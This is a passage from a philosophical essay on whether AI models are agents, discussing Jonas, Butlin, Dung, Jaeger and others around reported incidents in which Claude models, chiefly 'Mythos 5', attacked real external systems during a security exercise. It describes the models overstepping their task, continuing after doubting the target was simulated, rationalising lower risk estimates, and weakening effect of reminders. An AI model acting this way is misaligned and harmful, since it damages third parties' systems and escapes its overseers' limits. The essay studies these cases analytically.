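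The researchers also reran the model from the point just before it committed to its plan, with the evidence changed. When the signs that the target was real were stronger, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time in both cases. When a line in the text stated outright that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

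The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it later discovered its mistake, but in most reruns from that point it carried on.

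Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to hide what they had done or cooperated with each other. It was judging its own products, but it has agreed to let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently.

### Whose purpose?

Jonas would have asked whose purpose the models were carrying out. The people who set the exercise wanted to measure what the models could do on a practice target. Breaking into a stranger's computer did not serve their purpose or any other person's, but this does not show that the models had a purpose of their own. A torpedo that follows a hospital ship doesn't serve the navy's purpose either, and it doesn't acquire its own purpose by doing so.

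The comparison with a torpedo is incomplete because a torpedo cannot consider whether it has found the right ship. Mythos 5 wrote at one point that publishing its software in the real repository would be an attack and would not be okay, then decided that the repository was probably simulated. In this respect the model is more like Jonas's pilot, who can question an order. But the pilot also has ends of his own, such as getting home alive, that might lead him to disobey. If Anthropic is right that the models pursued nothing beyond the task, it found no such ends in them.

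Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Employees found a version trained without these tasks much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably made the model's conduct worse. Jonas could say that the model's persistence came from the company's wish for an instrument that did not give up easily.

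One experiment is harder to fit into his account. Researchers inserted a reminder that the model must deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the text, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It resembles the self-strengthening habits that Barandiaran and Rama describe. But a person's habits make up an identity that she maintains for years, whereas the momentum of Mythos 5 depended on the text of a single session and ended when the session did.

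### Learning to act for later results

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends a simple form of machine agency. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behaviour is action only if learning has connected it to an internal state that indicates something about the world. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets meets this condition, and so does AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. But Butlin does not think AlexNet pursues anything, because its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

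In reinforcement learning, what a program does now affects the situation it meets later. Butlin explains a common method, Q-learning, in which the program estimates the value of each action and corrects the estimate by this amount:

error = R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

R is the immediate reward, Q(now) is the estimated value of the action just taken, and Q(next) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a program has learned to value opening a door at 10. Picking up the key brings no reward, and the program has so far valued it at 0. When the program picks up the key, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 0 = 9. The estimated value of picking up the key rises, and the program comes to pick up keys because doing so leads to open doors.

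For Butlin, an agent is something that has learned to produce outputs because of what they lead to. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it has learned nothing. Samuel's checkers program probably would, since it learned to value positions by looking at later ones.

Butlin concluded that models trained only to predict text, such as GPT-3, fail because their predictions in training do not affect the text they see next. But developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks with many steps, so the models in the four incidents would probably pass. A model's parameters usually stop changing after training, but this does not matter to Butlin, since the earlier learning still explains what the model does.

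His account implies that two programs can behave identically even though only one is an agent, which Rosenblueth and Wiener could not have accepted. Suppose one program learns from rewards and engineers train a second to copy its moves. On his account, only the first is an agent, because only the first learned from the effects of its moves. Language models are trained in both ways, first by imitating human writing and then by learning from results.

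Butlin cites neither Jonas nor the cyberneticians. Jonas's obvious objection would be that the rewards reflect what the trainers want. Butlin can answer that he is explaining how a whole system can have a goal when a part such as a heart has only a function, and that the trainers' reasons for choosing a reward do not change what the program learned to do. He says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Read this way, his theory is compatible with Jonas's, because a system could be an agent in Butlin's sense and still serve only people's purposes.

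*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) also allows for artificial agents, but bases agency on what a system can do rather than how it learned. It defines an agent as a system that can model what would happen if it acted in different ways.

### Degrees of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung prefers to compare systems on five dimensions rather than use a single test, which has to give the same answer for a chess program and a person. Goal-directedness, in its simplest form, means seeking certain states in many situations, and Dung follows Dennett in ascribing goals where doing so helps predict or explain behaviour. Autonomy is the ability to start and continue acting without someone else's intervention, and to rely on learning. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world directly. Planning is the ability to pursue long-term goals, and intentionality is the ability to act for reasons,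 which may require reflecting on them.

Dung applies these dimensions to animals, chess programs, robots and language models, though the language models he discusses are mostly chatbots without tools. The last column of the table applies his dimensions to Mythos 5.

| Dimension | Bacterium | Chatbot without tools | Mythos 5 in the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks nutrients and avoids poisons | Best predicted as aiming to predict text accurately | Kept looking for the hidden text when one method failed |
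| Autonomy | Starts moving by itself | Waits for a prompt | Needed an instruction, then continued for hours |
| Efficacy | Changes its surroundings | Only produces text for people to act on | Changed real systems |
| Planning | Very little or none | Limited | Followed one plan for hundreds of actions |
| Intentionality | None | Doubtful | Gave reasons, but these did not reliably guide it |

The table shows why there is no simple answer to whether Mythos 5 is more of an agent than a bacterium. The bacterium needs no instruction, but it cannot plan. The last row is the least certain. Mythos 5 could discuss its reasons, but when a researcher asked why it was continuing despite a 5 per cent chance that its target was real, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent. People rationalise in the same way, so this alone does not show that it has no reasons. But better evidence changed what it wrote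 far more than what it did, which suggests that it did not act on some of its stated reasons.

Dung does not cite Jonas either, although he takes the claim that every living thing pursues goals in a minimal sense from the enactivists, who developed Varela's later ideas. For Jonas, the bacterium has something that these dimensions cannot measure, because it will die if it fails.

### Arguments from life

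Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry*, comes much closer to Jonas. He lists Jonas's *The Phenomenon of Life* among his references but builds his argument on the later theory of organisational closure. In his account, an organism makes the parts that make it, so its first goal is to keep existing, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm "always acts on behalf of an agent", and its goals come from outside even when a long training process hides their source. Jaeger explicitly denies that cybernetic feedback can give a system goals of its own, because feedback doesn't change the instructions and surroundings that someone else fixed for it.

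His second argument is that organisms lack the separation between software and hardware that computers have. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines. In a cell, enzymes read the DNA, but the cell makes those enzymes by reading DNA, and they work only in the chemical conditions that the rest of the cell maintains. The instructions and the equipment that reads them therefore produce each other. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm can imitate an organism but cannot be an agent in the way an organism is, even when it runs inside a robot.

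Jaeger also predicted that algorithms would remain unable to deal with ambiguous, badly defined situations. The models in the four incidents worked in such a situation for many hours. They often misjudged it, but the lack of a defined problem did not stop them. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly on the grounds that these systems operate within rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. The same evidence counts against their view. Nobody had programmed Mythos 5 to publish software in a public repository. It adopted that aim as a means to the assigned one, and the aim resembles the "subsidiary intentions" that Samuel said a program could have.

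These failures do not refute Jaeger's claim about where goals come from. A model may be able to solve any problem people give it and still have no reason of its own to solve one. The best reply is that a goal's origin does not settle whether a system now has that goal. Nobody chose to need water, and a soldier may come to care about a cause that others drilled into him. Jaeger can answer that the soldier already had a life of his own in which the cause could matter. His argument would then depend on whether a system has such a life, not on whether its goals came from outside.

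Barandiaran and Almendros use three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. The first is individuality, which requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. The second is normativity, which requires the system's standards of success to arise from what it needs to continue existing. The third is asymmetry, which requires the system to be the source of what it does. When a nurse washes and feeds a patient, for example, the patient benefits, but the nurse is the one acting.

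They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly meet the third. What a model computes does not affect the computer running it, and developers choose the measure of error used in training. A model responds to a prompt rather than starting on its own, but when it runs in an agent's loop, it can change the text that guides its next step. They cite Jonas among critics of computational theories of mind, and their second condition is close to his idea of need.

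As evidence that models lack standards of their own, they say that a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it. That claim is out of date, because the internal research model discovered without any human prompt that its internet was real. But their condition requires a model to have something to lose by its mistakes, which is different from noticing them.

They call a language model an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", whose behaviour has the structure of purposes because people wrote the text it learned from, but they do not conclude that it is trivial. They also concede that a philosopher who thinks the mind consists of drawing inferences from representations has little reason to deny that a language model is an agent. Someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella makes an inference, and a model can make the same one. The disagreement therefore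 depends on whether agency requires a self-maintaining body, and studying the model more closely will not resolve it.

The British neuroscientist Anil Seth gave a related argument about consciousness in 2025. The brain constantly predicts and regulates bodily states such as heartbeat and blood pressure, and Seth thinks that emotion and the basic experience of being alive grow out of this regulation. Making a computer more intelligent would not give it this kind of regulation. He considers conscious machines more plausible if engineers make them more like brains or living things. His conclusion resembles Jonas's, but he has drawn heavily on cybernetics, especially Ashby's work on how a system keeps its essential variables within limits. He uses regulation to help explain inner life, which Jonas complained that cybernetics left out.

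Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, also base consciousness on metabolism and leave open whether an artificial system could have it. They argue that whether a physical system computes something depends partly on how an observer divides it into states and draws its boundary. They think adding cameras and motors would not help, because these only turn light into numbers and numbers into movement. A critic could reply that the eye also turns light into nerve impulses. Bishop and Nasuto would answer that nerve cells keep themselves alive through metabolism.

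### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that language models are agents but denies that they are intelligent. He thinks engineers have built systems that can act successfully without intelligence. A dishwasher gets plates clean without understanding dirt, and a language model can write a letter without understanding it. As Barandiaran and Almendros summarise his view, an agent needs only the ability to do certain things and enough independence to do them without outside control.

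Floridi's definition, like the 1943 method, classifies a system mainly by what it does. Its advantage is that we can describe the four incidents without deciding what the models understood. But Barandiaran and Almendros think it is too broad, because it does not distinguish an action from something that merely happens. For example, a man acts when he reaches for a bicycle, but not when the wind pushes him towards it.

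Another critic, van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, rejects Floridi's claim that these systems lack intelligence and also questions whether they are agents. On her narrower definition, things have to be "up to" an agent. Whether to continue was up to Mythos 5 in the sense that nobody was directing its steps, but not in the sense that it chose the dispositions that made it continue. Requiring that choice may be too demanding, since people do not choose all of their dispositions either.

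The dispute is partly about what "agent" means. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a conference report, observes that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has experiences or moral responsibility. Striano, in *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, wants to loosen the traditional contrast between human agents and non-human instruments, and includes a section on the legacy of cybernetics. But a broader or narrower definition does not settle whether a system is dangerous, whether it can be blamed, or whether anything matters to it.

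### Danger

A system can be dangerous if it pursues a goal effectively, whether or not the goal is its own. Proving that the Claude models had no purposes would not have made the organisations whose systems they entered any safer. In 1960, Wiener warned about machines that act too fast for people to correct. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) quotes this warning when tracing modern AI back to cybernetics.

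Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. These figures probably overstate the rate in ordinary use, because another program was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers could measure the danger and find that it had fallen without deciding whether the models had purposes in Jonas's sense.

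Dung thinks that goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning all bear on whether an AI system might seek power at people's expense. A system that has to wait for prompts, or for people to carry out its suggestions, is easier to stop. But he thinks a system without autonomy or efficacy could still do great harm by deceiving people, or if someone used it to attack others.

Jonas's defenders can reply that where a goal comes from affects what kind of danger it poses. Telling a hungry animal that hunting is outside its task will not stop it, but the reminder usually stopped Mythos 5 when it came last in the text. It is reasonable to expect an instrument with no needs to be easier to correct than a creature with needs, but this is not guaranteed. The reminder lost much of its effect within three turns, and a system can also resist correction in order to complete its task, like the coffee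 robot that hides its switch.

### Responsibility

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada defines an agent as morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. By this standard, responsibility requires more than causing harm, since storms cause harm but it makes no sense to punish them.

Jonas's argument bears on punishment. To punish someone is to do something bad for them, so no one could punish a system for which nothing can be bad. Developers can retrain Mythos 5 so that it behaves better, but that is more like repairing a car's brakes than sending its driver to prison.

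But having needs is not enough for responsibility. A bacterium has needs, and nobody blames it for an infection. Many philosophers think that a responsible agent must also be able to recognise reasons and act on them. This requirement gives the other side its best argument, because Opus 4.7 attacked less often when it had signs that the attack was unauthorised. An agent that reliably changed its conduct for good reasons would have one of the abilities that make it fair to hold adults, but not small children, responsible.

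Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed a middle position in 2004. They argued that an artificial agent can be accountable for a wrong without being responsible in the sense that would make blame appropriate. An agent is accountable in their sense if people can identify it as the source of the wrong and correct or remove it. This fits the four incidents well, because the models were the immediate source of the harm, while people had misconfigured the test, left its limits unstated and decided how to train the models.

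In his later book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that people's responsibility grows with their technological power over things they can harm. Denying that a machine is responsible for harm makes it more important to find out which people were.

### Whether anything matters to the system

Jonas's argument applies most directly to whether success or failure matters to a system. A fox that fails to catch food for long enough starves. The Mythos 5 session ran out of time while the model was preparing another piece of software, before it had finished its task. By contrast with the fox, failing did not change the model's parameters, and other copies could go on running. The model lost no reward either, since a test run does not normally feed any reward back into it.

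Defenders of machine agency often agree that goals alone are not enough. Dung says that a system can be minimally goal-directed without its interests mattering to it in any morally important way. He mentions the proposal that those interests might begin to matter if the system could reflect on and endorse them. A machine could then care about something without having a metabolism. But a system trained on human writing can easily produce statements endorsing an interest, so researchers would need evidence that the endorsement had lasting effects on what the system did.

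Another proposal, in Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, starts from the idea that experiences that feel good or bad represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. Reinforcement learning trains systems to estimate the value of situations and actions, so it may produce something with part of this structure. Butlin treats consciousness as a separate requirement, so a low estimate of value would not by itself be a feeling of disappointment.

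If Seth is right that consciousness depends on the regulation of a living body, current language models almost certainly lack such feelings. The strongest reply is that this regulation may explain how animals came to have feelings, but other things might have feelings without it. A patient in intensive care can still be in pain when machines breathe for her and clean her blood and drugs keep up her blood pressure. Jonas could answer that her cells are still alive and maintaining themselves. They are, but doctors know of no way to separate her living cells from the activity of her brain to find out which of them the pain requires.
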